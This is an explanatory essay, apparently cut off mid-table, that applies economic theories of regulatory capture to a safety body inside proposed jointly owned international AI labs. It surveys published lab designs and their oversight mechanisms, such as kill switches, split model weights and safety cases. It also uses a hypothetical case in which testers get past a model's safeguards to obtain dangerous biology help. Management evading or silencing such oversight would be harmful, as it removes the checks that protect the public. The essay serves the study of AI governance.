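# Regulatory capture theory and its critics, applied to a safety body inside an international AI lab

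## What is regulatory capture, and what would a safety body inside an international AI lab be?

Regulatory capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the organisations it oversees, at the expense of the public. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have written about it since the 1950s, mostly to explain why government agencies that license or inspect an industry so often seem to end up on its side. The suspicion dates back at least to 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railroad president to make use of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that supervised the railroads, rather than seek the repeal of the law behind it. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal", and that with age it would come round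 to the railroads' views.

Later writers have quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it proves only that one interested observer made a prediction.

The same worry now applies to AI. Several researchers have proposed that governments build advanced AI together in a jointly owned laboratory, and some of them would include a safety body that judges whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. This body would work alongside the people whose plans it judges, and the same governments would back both.

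### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss use the term "regulatory capture" more narrowly than the press does. They say it occurs when regulation, either in the law or in how an agency applies it, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what the regulated industry wants, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

Under that definition, capture must be a repeated pattern that firms knowingly worked for, so a single lenient decision or a rule that happens to profit an industry does not qualify. Carpenter and Moss note that an industry may benefit from its regulator through coincidence, mistakes or gradual drift inside the bureaucracy, and that a rule which serves the public may incidentally profit some firms. They admit that requiring evidence of intent will make investigators miss real cases, but they accept this because they think observers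 diagnose capture far too often. Capture also comes in degrees, from a weak form in which oversight still does some good to a strong form in which the public would be better off without it.

Older writers thought of capture as established firms getting the regulator to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which organised firms get rules loosened or enforcement relaxed. This kind is more likely in an AI lab, because management would gain from a quicker or gentler safety review. Carpenter and Moss use "industry" as shorthand for the captor and allow that other groups, such as a labour union, could also bend regulation to their own ends. Inside a lab, then, capture means that the people being overseen repeatedly and intentionally turn oversight from its public purpose towards their own interests.

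Any such definition is weakest in its reliance on the public interest. Some people would measure the public interest by what democratic majorities repeatedly vote for, others by the calculations of welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these measures, but ask anyone who alleges capture to first state an account of the public interest that others can challenge and, if it is wrong, overturn. The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* summarises a panel discussion in which Neomi Rao, a law professor, was more pessimistic. She found it difficult even to imagine an uncaptured regime, because the public interest is so hard to define. A safety body has a practical substitute in its mandate, the purpose and powers that the lab's founding agreement gives it. The substitute is imperfect, because the governments that own the lab also write the agreement.

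### A release and a three-month delay

A hypothetical case helps distinguish capture from things that resemble it. Suppose several governments own an AI lab. Its management, the director and senior staff who run it day to day, has finished training a model and wants to release it next month. In the safety body's tests, people without specialist training got past the model's safeguards and obtained help with dangerous biology. Fixing the safeguards and repeating the tests would take three months, but the lab releases the model on schedule.

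Management may have persuaded the safety body with a good argument. For example, the engineers who built the model may have been the first to notice that the testers used settings no outside user could reach. Oversight has to allow for this kind of influence, because the people who build a system often know most about it. The safety body may also have made an honest mistake in reading its own results. It may have lacked the staff or computing power to repeat a disputed test before the deadline. Or its mandate may only let it advise, in which case it could report the finding accurately and the member states, the governments that fund and own the lab, could still approve the release.

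All of these cases end with the same model being released to the public, but none of them is capture. Capture would require management to set out to sway the safety body's judgement, succeed, and do so again at later releases.

Capture can overlap with a lack of resources or a weak mandate. If management cut the safety body's computing budget after an unwelcome finding, the lack of resources is a means of capture. A weak mandate can be one too. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers the capture of legislation as well as of agencies, so it would include a company or future director lobbying the founding governments for a body without powers. Whether an under-resourced or powerless overseer has been captured depends on who left it that way and why.

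Sidney Shapiro, another law professor on the panel, was more willing to infer capture from results, arguing that an agency that frequently adopts rules in favour of the firms it regulates "raises at least an inference of capture". Carpenter and Moss would call that insufficient. The disagreement matters more for a lab than for an ordinary agency. A regulator that issues hundreds of rulings gives outsiders a pattern to examine, but a lab might make only a few large release decisions a year, so evidence of capture would take years to accumulate by either standard.

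### The labs that people have proposed

No lab of this kind is operating yet. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states would be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory, with more than €1 billion for its first phase, partly in computing time and engineering help. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. An advisory committee will help choose the management, the first scientific priorities and the rules for sharing public computing power, but safety review is not among these tasks. Any conclusion about the capture of a safety body in a jointly owned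 lab is therefore an inference from published designs, research on capture elsewhere and the experience of overseers inside other organisations.

The designs differ first in who would own the lab. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership that might contract with leading companies for access to their technology. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two rivals to back a single lab. Public AI (2025) presents a plan by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for an "Airbus for AI", which would pool the efforts of Europe and other countries that trail the United States and China. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pairs a US-led allied project with a separate international agency, so an overseer would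 sit outside the lab.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would permit the development of very high-risk AI only inside a joint international lab. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities for the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for governing such a lab, and compares the joint lab with a purely national "AGI Manhattan Project". The biosafety precedent suits the three-month case, since a containment laboratory has to control what leaves the building.

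The most detailed plan for a jointly owned lab with a safety body comes from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project, named after Europe's shared particle-physics laboratory, that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. A Member Representative Board would sit at the top, with one political representative from each country and votes that might be weighted partly by each country's investment. It would appoint the Executive Director and could replace them. It would also appoint the safety body, called the Scaling and Deployment Board, a group of independent experts outside the Executive Director's authority. A second expert group, the Mission Alignment Board, would look after long-term strategy.

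The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise the member states and management on whether to scale up a programme or distribute a model. It would also work with management to write the lab's Safety and Security Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs once it passes a given level of capability. The member states would approve the framework, and the board would then audit how the lab applies it. The board and the Director of Security, whom the Executive Director appoints and can dismiss, would share responsibility for daily compliance. The board would therefore audit compliance for which it was partly responsible, under rules it had helped to write. This is not capture, but it gives the board its own reasons to find that all is well, even without pressure from management. Petropoulos and colleagues want parts of the Mission Alignment Board's audits published and protected from management's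 influence, but for the Scaling and Deployment Board's audits they ask only for independence.

In the three-month case, this board would report its finding and the member states would decide. It is unclear whether the board could do more. Petropoulos and colleagues describe its recommendations as advisory, but they also have the member states approve scaling and dissemination decisions "proposed by" the board. If such decisions require a proposal from the board, it could hold up a release by not proposing it.

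*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a very different plan. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation. Votes would follow equity: 52% for the United States, 15% for the eight other founding countries together, 10% for countries in good standing with the project, and 23% for later investors, among whom only countries could vote. The project would contract one or more companies to develop AGI.

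The plan ends with a draft treaty in plain English that contains no safety body. The treaty defines safe models as ones that have gone through extensive testing to minimise the risk that people lose control of them, but it does not specify who would do the testing. It mentions an expert committee once, to decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. Development would follow a responsible scaling policy, a written commitment that ties further development to safeguards. A supermajority of the voting share would have to agree on that policy. The firmest checks are physical. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each country would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Forethought intends these checks to stop the United States from seizing the project. They protect governments from one another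 but do little to help a tester who finds a worrying result.

When to deploy a model counts as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore block a release alone, and could approve one with about 15 more percentage points of the vote. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States could seek the missing votes from later investors and ignore the other founders. The contractor's own staff would most likely hold any finding that would justify a three-month delay, and the draft does not require the contractor to show it to the governments before they vote.

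In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a far stronger safety body for a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. It would be a civilian board of technical experts whose powers come from an act of Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a model at a new scale of computing power or to use a new model in its own research. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. One team would audit the project's safety practices and another would estimate the probability of catastrophe, to keep risk measurement separate from risk management.

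This reverses the burden of proof. Under the European plan, someone has to act on the finding to stop the release. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the finding would leave the technical team without a convincing safety case, and the project would be paused until the board voted to let it continue. Her list of checkpoints covers training and internal use and does not mention public release, but she also wants the board to be able to halt deployment. She expects pauses, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Management would also gain far more by winning over a board with this much power.

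States can keep the final say more directly than any of these plans suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict AI development without creating a common lab, would let any one government on its Executive Council veto the decisions of its technical body.

### Who plays which part

Capture theory usually involves a legislature that creates an agency, an industry that the agency regulates, and a public that the agency should protect. The table compares these roles with a historical case, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until it was abolished. Carpenter and Moss consider it the American case closest to a full demonstration of capture.

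| Role in capture theory | Airline regulation in the United States | A jointly owned AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Congress | Member states, through the founding agreement and the governing board |
| Agency | Civil Aeronautics Board | Safety body |
| Industry | Airlines | Management, or a company under contract |
| Public | Passengers and other citizens | Citizens of the member states and everyone else whom the models affect |

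The parallel is weakest on the industry side, because a safety body would oversee only one lab. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated many airlines, which could disagree with one another and whose records it could compare. Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, an economist on the panel, thought agencies were especially prone to capture when they regulate only a few organisations, and noted that some also depend on those organisations for money. He cited no study, but a safety body funded by the lab would be an extreme case of both.

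Forethought's plan would allow the older kind of capture, in which incumbents keep competitors out, even though the lab contains no rival firms. Member countries would agree to train models using more than 10^27 operations only with the project's approval, so the organisation building AGI would also license its potential competitors. If a safety body advised on those licences, management would have a reason to want it to be strict with outsiders and lenient with the project.

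The legislature is an even worse fit. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board but did not own the airlines, whereas member states would own the lab. In the European plan, the same Member Representative Board appoints the Executive Director and the safety experts, approves the safety framework and decides on major releases. A government that has paid billions for the lab may be as eager as the director to release a model next month. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could rely on Congress for support against an executive branch that was running the project. An international lab has no separate legislature to support its safety body. The closest substitute would be to write the body's powers into the founding treaty, so that governments could weaken them only by openly amending it. Whether pressure from the owners counts as capture or is simply their right depends on whether the owners are among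 those the body is meant to oversee.

It would also be harder to say who the public is. Citizens of the member states could at least hold their own representatives to account, and Petropoulos and colleagues rely on this because their Member Representative Board would have no formal outside overseer. People in other countries would have no representatives to hold to account. Forethought concedes that its proposed founding group is unrepresentative of most of the world's population and unjust to it, and tries to compensate by giving countries in good standing a share of the equity. Those countries would then also stand to lose from a three-month delay.

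They might never hear of the delay anyway. Petropoulos and colleagues want the lab to be open by default, with exceptions for security, and a finding that a model helps untrained people with dangerous biology might well be an exception. If the safety body then withdrew the finding, nobody outside the lab and its governing board could ask whether the body had been wrong or had given in to pressure.

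## Why did economists conclude that industries acquire their regulators?

Political scientists described capture some twenty years before economists explained it. In 1952 Samuel Huntington argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission had come to depend on the railroads for political support. In 1955 Marver Bernstein described a life cycle of regulatory agencies. In his account, reformers win an agency after a long campaign and it regulates energetically at first, but the public loses interest and the ageing agency settles down to protect the industry. Altshuler credits the political scientists of the 1950s with describing capture and George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, with giving the economic reasons for it.

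Stigler and Claire Friedland looked for evidence that regulation lowered electricity prices for consumers and found none, as Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recount in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2021 essay collection. This led Stigler to ask why a regulation that fails at its stated purpose would exist, and why it would last.

### What an industry buys

In 1971, Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and then run mainly for its benefit. The view that he and his successors developed can be called exchange theory, because in it regulation goes to whoever offers politicians and officials the most support, money or jobs in return.

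The state has something to sell because it alone may coerce people. It can tax them and tell firms and households what they may do, whether or not they consent. An industry can use this power in four ways.

- **Subsidy.** American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, whether or not they carried any mail.
- **Control of entry.** The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938.
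- **Control of substitutes and complements.** Butter producers would like the state to hold back margarine and encourage bread.
- **Price-fixing.** Firms that have already shut out newcomers may still undercut one another, so they want an official body to hold prices up.

Stigler thought most industries would rather have control of entry than cash. His example was the quota system that limited oil imports. He estimated that it cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, and that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy would have drawn new firms into refining, and they would have shared it until little was left for each. Stigler therefore hypothesized that any industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

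### How it pays, and why the public does not outbid it

In Stigler's account, political parties sell regulation to industries. A party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. It can contribute to campaigns, lend executives as fund-raisers, give jobs to party workers, rally its own members and try to calm the people who would lose from the regulation. Stigler also guessed that many legislators are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so an industry can easily reward a congressman by hiring his firm.

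It is less obvious why the losers put up with this, since they usually far outnumber the winners. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion in higher oil prices came to about $25 a person each year. Few people would study import policy to save that much, and voting would hardly help them if they did, because a voter chooses a representative for several years and on many issues at once. A refiner with millions at stake has good reason to learn the details. In Stigler's account, a legislator would gladly oppose such schemes if doing so won elections, but one who turns down ten large industries faces ten groups determined to elect someone more obliging, while the people each refusal protected scarcely notice.

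A group that knows what it wants must also act together to get it. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why this is harder for large groups. Every member benefits from a successful campaign, including those who contributed nothing, so each is tempted to leave the contributing to others. If five firms share the gain, one of them may find it worth paying for the whole campaign, and all of them can see who has not contributed. If fifty million consumers share it, no single contribution makes a difference that the contributor would notice.

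Stigler cited Olson only in a footnote and admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. Later writers made the link explicit. For example, Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, treat Olson's collective action problem as the reason concentrated industries beat the broader public.

Stigler thought industries get only some of what they want from regulation. Politicians give small firms more influence than a market would, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Official procedures take time and money. Outsiders also influence decisions, such as whether a railroad can close an unprofitable line.

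### Truck weights and barbers' licences

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of American state law. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads, mostly on short journeys. He reasoned that if interest groups shaped these limits, states should allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where the railroads' average haul was long, since trucks threatened the railroads less there. He also included the share of roads with a good surface, to represent the public's concern about road damage.

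For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had the effects Stigler expected and together accounted for half of the variation in weight limits between states. Each extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the three factors accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler wrote as if all three effects were.

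The pattern fits exchange theory, but a legislature that cared only about safety might have set similar limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Daniel Carpenter's work, point out that rail hauls tend to be long where people live far apart, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people in such places. Stigler also mentions a rule that is harder to explain as a safety measure. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Protecting the roads doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since stopping at a second station hardly increases the damage a truck does.

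Stigler's other test used occupational licensing. For each of eleven occupations, including barbers, dentists and embalmers, he recorded the year in which each state first required a licence. He expected earlier licensing where an occupation was large, because it had more votes, and where its members lived in big cities, because they could organise more easily. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but several of the other 13 went the opposite way. Stigler called the results "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese note that the results could also be explained without capture, since states may have introduced licences first where there were most customers to protect from bad practitioners.

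Most occupations serve a scattered public, but veterinarians had one well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. Stigler found that states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. He read this as resistance from the farmers, a compact group that would have paid for the restriction.

Both tests show at most that regulation sometimes follows the interests of organised groups. They do not show how often, and neither could have shown that it does so "as a rule".

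### Why the regulator stops short of the monopoly price

Sam Peltzman, a former doctoral student of Stigler's, thought the 1971 article overstated how completely the industry wins. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), he reported that he and Stigler had independently concluded that a regulator will not serve a single economic interest exclusively. He then put Stigler's argument into mathematical form to show why.

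In Peltzman's model, a regulator sets a price to maximize political support, M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with profit, because the industry is grateful. Up to a point, a higher price also raises profit, so the regulator has to trade one group's support against the other's. It chooses the price at which a small increase would gain as much support from the industry as it would lose from consumers.

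An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that consumers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and that each unit costs 20 to make. Competition would push the price down to 20, where profit is zero. A monopolist would charge 60, sell 40 units and earn 1,600. Now suppose that the regulator's support equals profit minus 40 for each unit of price above 20:

M = π − 40(p − 20)

Since profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), support simplifies to (p − 20)(60 − p). It is zero at p = 20 and p = 60, and highest at p = 40.

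| Price | Units sold | Industry profit | Support lost among consumers | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (competitive) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| 40 (regulator's choice) | 60 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 60 (monopoly) | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

The regulator sets the price at 40, which gives the industry a profit of 1,200 out of a possible 1,600. Raising the price from 30 to 40 adds 500 to profit and loses 400 in consumer support, so the regulator gains from it. Raising it from 40 to 50 would add only 300 to profit and lose another 400 in support.

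The figure of 40 for the strength of consumers' reaction is arbitrary, but the general result does not depend on it. Near the monopoly price, further increases add almost nothing to profit, but consumers still object to each one. Any reaction from consumers therefore leads the regulator to set a price below the monopoly price, and a stronger reaction leads to a lower price. If the strength is 20, the regulator sets a price of 50, and if consumers do not react at all, it sets the monopoly price of 60. Peltzman concluded that even the best-organised cartel gets less from a government than it would if it could organise itself privately.

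Two further results are relevant to any overseer that has to keep several parties content. The simple formula above leaves out Peltzman's assumption that each extra unit of profit brings a little less support than the one before. Under that assumption, a regulator splits losses between producers and consumers. If the industry's fixed costs rise, a monopolist would leave the price unchanged, but Peltzman's regulator raises it somewhat, so consumers absorb part of the loss. Peltzman also expected regulation to favour producers in depressions and consumers in booms.

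The regulator also gains by treating the losers unequally. It can offer a low price to the consumers who would protest most and charge the others more to make up the difference. Some of the losers then have a reason to defend the arrangement.

The model also changed how economists interpreted the puzzle that had prompted Stigler's work. Regulation could have substantial effects in some markets and years and still appear ineffective on average. Peltzman noted that Stigler and Friedland's own estimates showed no effect on electricity prices in 1912, but prices about 10% lower in 1937.

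### Becker's competing pressure groups

Peltzman's *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989) named two articles as the theory's major developments since Stigler, his own from 1976 and one from 1983 by Gary Becker, another Chicago economist. Becker shifted attention from the regulator to the groups competing for influence. In his model, groups spend money and effort on political pressure, and the balance of that pressure determines what the government does. Taxes on some groups fund subsidies to others, so one group gains influence only at another's expense. Each group keeps spending until another dollar of pressure would return no more than a dollar.

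A group's strength relative to its opponents therefore matters more than its absolute strength, and even an ineffective lobby can win if its opponents are less effective. Becker also gave a reason to expect some limit to the waste that lobbying causes. Taxes and restrictions usually cost the losers more than they bring the winners, and the gap grows as the transfer gets larger. In the example above, raising the price from 20 to 30 costs consumers 750 and gives the industry 700. Raising it from 50 to 60 costs consumers 450 and gives the industry only 100, so consumers have more than four times as much at stake. Opponents of a very wasteful favour therefore have much more reason to fight than its beneficiaries do.

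This is a more hopeful picture than Stigler's, but it depends on whether the losers can organise. Consumers who lose 450 between them will resist only if they know about the loss and can overcome Olson's collective action problem.

### Too many exceptions to the rule

The phrase "as a rule" was the easiest part of Stigler's claim to criticize. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, wrote in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues that his experience made the claim very hard to believe. He listed rules that industry had fought, including a 2014 requirement that new cars have rear-view cameras, which was projected to cost more than $600 million a year and which car makers strenuously opposed. In his view, officials adopted such rules because they thought the rules were a good idea. He would have accepted the claim if Stigler had written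 "in some important cases" instead.

Carrigan and Coglianese are kinder to Stigler, noting that he also wrote that large industries do not always get what they want, and that he never offered evidence on how common capture was. But they add that he assumed private and public interests conflict without establishing it, when a regulation can serve both. Coglianese, writing alone in ProMarket, adds that Stigler treated the state as a single actor and did not separate the legislature that passes a law from the agency that applies it. That is a serious gap, because an industry may lose the fight over a law and still win over the officials who carry it out.

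Events soon raised a harder objection to Stigler's view that incumbents acquire and defend regulation for their own benefit. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed much of its control over prices and entry in airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, often against the resistance of incumbents. Meanwhile the government was adding environmental, consumer and workplace rules that industries had opposed. Neither trend seemed to fit the idea that the industry is usually the highest bidder for regulation.

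Peltzman saw part of this from inside. In 1970 and 1971 he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee that wanted more competition among railroads and truckers. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned the committee's members and told them to abandon the plan, because most congressional districts had a few trucking firms and a branch of the truckers' union, and these groups were lobbying hard. The committee dropped it. A few years later, as president, Ford told one of his economic advisers to make transport deregulation the council's top priority, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's agenda.

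Peltzman argues that regulated rates had financed subsidies from some customers to others until the profits behind this arrangement disappeared. The largest railroad had gone bankrupt, and Congress was covering its losses of several billion dollars. Inflation had also made falling prices in any large sector politically valuable. This explanation preserves part of exchange theory, since politicians still respond to costs and support. But it was made after the fact, and Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends.

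In his fiftieth-anniversary essay, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he calls the 1971 idea of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative". He keeps part of it by separating the creation of a regulator from its operation. He argues that industries often resist new regulation, perhaps in most cases. But once the agency exists, the industry has the strongest reason to deal with it every day, and it usually plays a prominent part in what the agency does.

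Richard Epstein, a law professor writing in the same 2021 collection, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at publicity. An industry can lose badly when an issue is notorious, because popular pressure overwhelms it. Once public attention has moved on, the industry can weaken the new rules through small changes that few people notice. This offers an explanation for why agencies age as Bernstein described.

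### What management could pay with

In Stigler's exchange theory, industries reward elected politicians with votes and campaign money. The experts on a jointly owned lab's safety body do not stand for election, so management could not reward them this way. A company under contract to run the lab might contribute to campaigns in its own country, but that would give it influence over a government rather than over the safety body.

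In Peltzman's model, a regulator wants political support partly because it brings benefits such as secure tenure and gentler treatment from the committees that set budgets. A safety body would want much the same, including reappointment, money, staff posts and enough computing power to run its tests. If management controls any of these, it could offer them in return for favorable decisions.

In the case of the three-month delay, the safety body needs a lot of compute to repeat its tests for dangerous biology. Management could grant the request at once, or leave it queued behind the next model's training until the release date has passed. Neither side would have to mention a bargain. After two or three releases, both would know which kinds of findings are followed by prompt help.

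Compute is a poor inducement, though, because a safety body with more of it finds more problems. A director who wanted lenient oversight would do better to offer things that don't improve the tests, such as grander titles, a place in planning meetings, extra policy posts, or the prospect of a good job later. An outside auditor could check whether the body's staff and standing grow while its capacity to test stays flat. If the founding agreement guaranteed the body its own budget and a fixed share of the lab's compute, management would lose most of these inducements.

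The economist Andrei Shleifer, writing in the same collection, notes that politicians also sometimes impose a burden to collect favours for lifting it. His research on the rules that small firms around the world must meet before opening suggested that some exist to attract bribes. Similarly, a safety body short of money might learn that it can gain extra staff by raising a well-timed objection and keep them by dropping it. Outsiders would then see it raise many concerns but block nothing.

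### A public that cannot bid

Exchange theory fits the lab best in its account of who loses. A few hundred managers and engineers, and perhaps one contractor, would gain from an early release. The risk is spread across everyone in the world, because a model that helps somebody make a pathogen could harm people anywhere. The people at risk have no common government or joint vote, and Olson's collective action problem grows with their number.

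Pandemic risk might draw more public attention than the oil quotas did. The quotas cost a consumer $25 a year, which was too little to think about. A person could lose everything in a pandemic, and even a small chance of that may be worth learning about. People would still be tempted to leave the campaigning to others.

People also cannot react to what they do not know. In the price example, the regulator moves from 40 to 60 when consumers stop reacting. If a lab classified the finding about dangerous biology, the public would likewise not react to a release, and the safety body could face displeasure only from management and the member states. Publishing the finding would restore some of the public's influence, even if the safety body gained no new power.

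Stigler's veterinarians suggest another way to do this. A compact group with a clear interest in opposing their licensing delayed it. For a lab, the nearest equivalent may be the public health and biosecurity agencies of the member states, which would have to deal with an outbreak. If those agencies had the right to see the test results and object, management would face an organised opponent with its own staff and its own reasons to keep paying attention.

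Peltzman's point about divided losers works in the opposite direction. Forethought would give equity to countries outside the founding group, which would turn some of the people who bear the risk into people who profit from a quick release. Including those countries may justify this, but the remaining losers would be fewer and weaker.

Management may have to accept a strict safety body at the founding, when governments and newspapers are watching, even if it never wanted one. On Peltzman's restatement, that early strictness would be weak evidence of how the body behaves later. If Epstein is right, the danger would come years afterwards, when the safety body and management revise the framework of required safeguards and hardly anyone outside the lab reads the new version. Peltzman's regulator spreads losses among the affected groups, so a lab that has fallen behind its rivals or overrun its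 budget would be likelier to get a lenient review than one comfortably ahead, although its haste may make the model more dangerous.

### A ban on rivals as control of entry

Forethought's ban on unapproved training runs above a set size is the measure in the published designs closest to the regulation Stigler had in mind. His reasoning about the refiners applies almost unchanged. A subsidy for AI development would attract competitors who want a share of it, whereas a ban would keep them out and let the existing project keep the gains. If he is right, a company hoping for the contract would lobby harder for the ban than for public money, and would describe the ban as a safety measure.

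The ban might still be a good safety measure, because having fewer organisations train the most powerful models could reduce racing and the number of places from which a dangerous model might leak. The project's profit from the ban would therefore not show why governments adopted it.

Defenders of the oil import quotas said that they protected national defence. Stigler replied that a tariff would have done the same job more cheaply and sent the profits of exclusion to the treasury. The founders of an international AI lab could similarly be asked whether licensing any developer that passes the same tests would protect the public as well as a ban on other developers. If it would, the ban mostly protects the project. If the danger comes from the number of developers rather than the carelessness of some, licences would not be enough, and the founders would have a good reason for the ban. In either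 case, taxing the project's monopoly profits for the benefit of countries outside it would reduce the incentive to seek a ban for the sake of profit.

Stigler ended his article by arguing that it was pointless to preach to the members of a captured commission. The only way to get a different commission, he wrote, was to change its political support and reward its members on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry. For a lab's safety body, that would mean management has no say in its experts' reappointment, pay, staffing or compute.

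## How does an overseer's private information make it worth capturing?

In Stigler's account, an industry courts officials because they can coerce people on its behalf. The safety body in the European plan would mostly advise and could coerce almost nobody. Such a body is still worth capturing, because the member states may learn what its tests found only if it tells them. If management could get the body to keep quiet, it would not need to win a vote on the governing board.

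Economists study this problem with a three-tier model. An owner relies on a supervisor for information about a supervised party, and those two may agree to keep some of it from the owner. Here the member states are the owner, the safety body is the supervisor and management is the supervised party.

### The engineer who counts faulty parts

The economist Jean Tirole developed the model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1986. In one of its examples, a factory owner cannot tell good parts from faulty ones on delivery. A production engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces.

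If the owner can see everything that passes between the engineer and the worker, a flat salary is enough to keep the engineer honest. The engineer gains nothing by lying, and the owner can dock the worker's pay according to the report. But suppose the worker can secretly do the engineer favours. Each faulty piece reported costs the worker money, so both gain if the engineer underreports and they share the savings. In this version the engineer can also forge the count, which makes the reports worthless. The owner would do better not to hire an engineer, unless part of the engineer's pay could depend on a later sign of quality, such as customers' complaints.

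Tirole expected most of these favours to involve no money, because a payment is evidence of a deal. He drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state offices and tobacco factories usually sided with their workers and gave senior managers little reliable information. In return they got a calmer workplace, and when something went wrong the workers blamed people higher up. A safety body might value the same kind of peace, which management could provide by answering its requests promptly and never disputing its work in front of the member states.

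### Evidence that an overseer can hide but not forge

Supervisors in real organisations are seldom as free to lie as that engineer. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in a journal in 1991) gives the supervisor less freedom and applies the model to regulation. Congress wants to pay a monopoly no more than it needs to, but does not know whether the firm's technology is cheap or expensive to run. A regulatory agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can hand over the proof or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot invent proof.

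The firm has a reason to suppress only one of these findings, that its costs are low. A high-cost firm makes no excess profit whatever the agency reports, but a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and keep the difference, so it is willing to pay the agency to stay silent. If the agency reports that it found nothing, Congress cannot tell whether that is true or the agency hid the proof.

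The condition that prevents a deal follows in a few steps. Call management's gain from concealment *G*. Management will give up at most *G* to get silence. Favours lose value on the way, since a job offer or a flattering appointment costs the giver more than it is worth to the receiver, and both sides risk exposure. Let *k* be the share that reaches the supervisor. The most that silence can bring the supervisor is then *k* × *G*. Now let the owner pay a reward *R* for disclosing adverse evidence, which the supervisor forgoes by claiming to have found nothing. Disclosure is at least as attractive as silence when

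*R* ≥ *k* × *G*

Laffont and Tirole write the same condition in terms of the cost of delivering a favour. If management must spend 1 + λ to give the supervisor something worth 1, then *k* equals 1/(1 + λ). The owner has no reason to pay more than the minimum, so the reward equals *k* × *G*. A high salary cannot replace this reward, because the supervisor collects a salary whatever it reports.

A favour is worth less to the overseer than it costs management, so the owner can outbid management while spending less. Management must spend 1 + λ to match a reward that costs the owner 1.

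### The price of an honest report

Suppose, with invented numbers for the three-month delay, that releasing on schedule is worth 100 to management, that 30% of any favour reaches the safety body's members, and that their tests find adverse evidence at one release in five. The reward for disclosure must then be at least 30. The member states pay it only when the body discloses something, so it costs them an average of 6 per release. If they can cut management's gain from releasing on schedule to 40, the required reward falls to 12 and its average cost to 2.4.

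| Management's gain from silence | Share of a favour that gets through | Reward needed for disclosure | Expected cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 6 |
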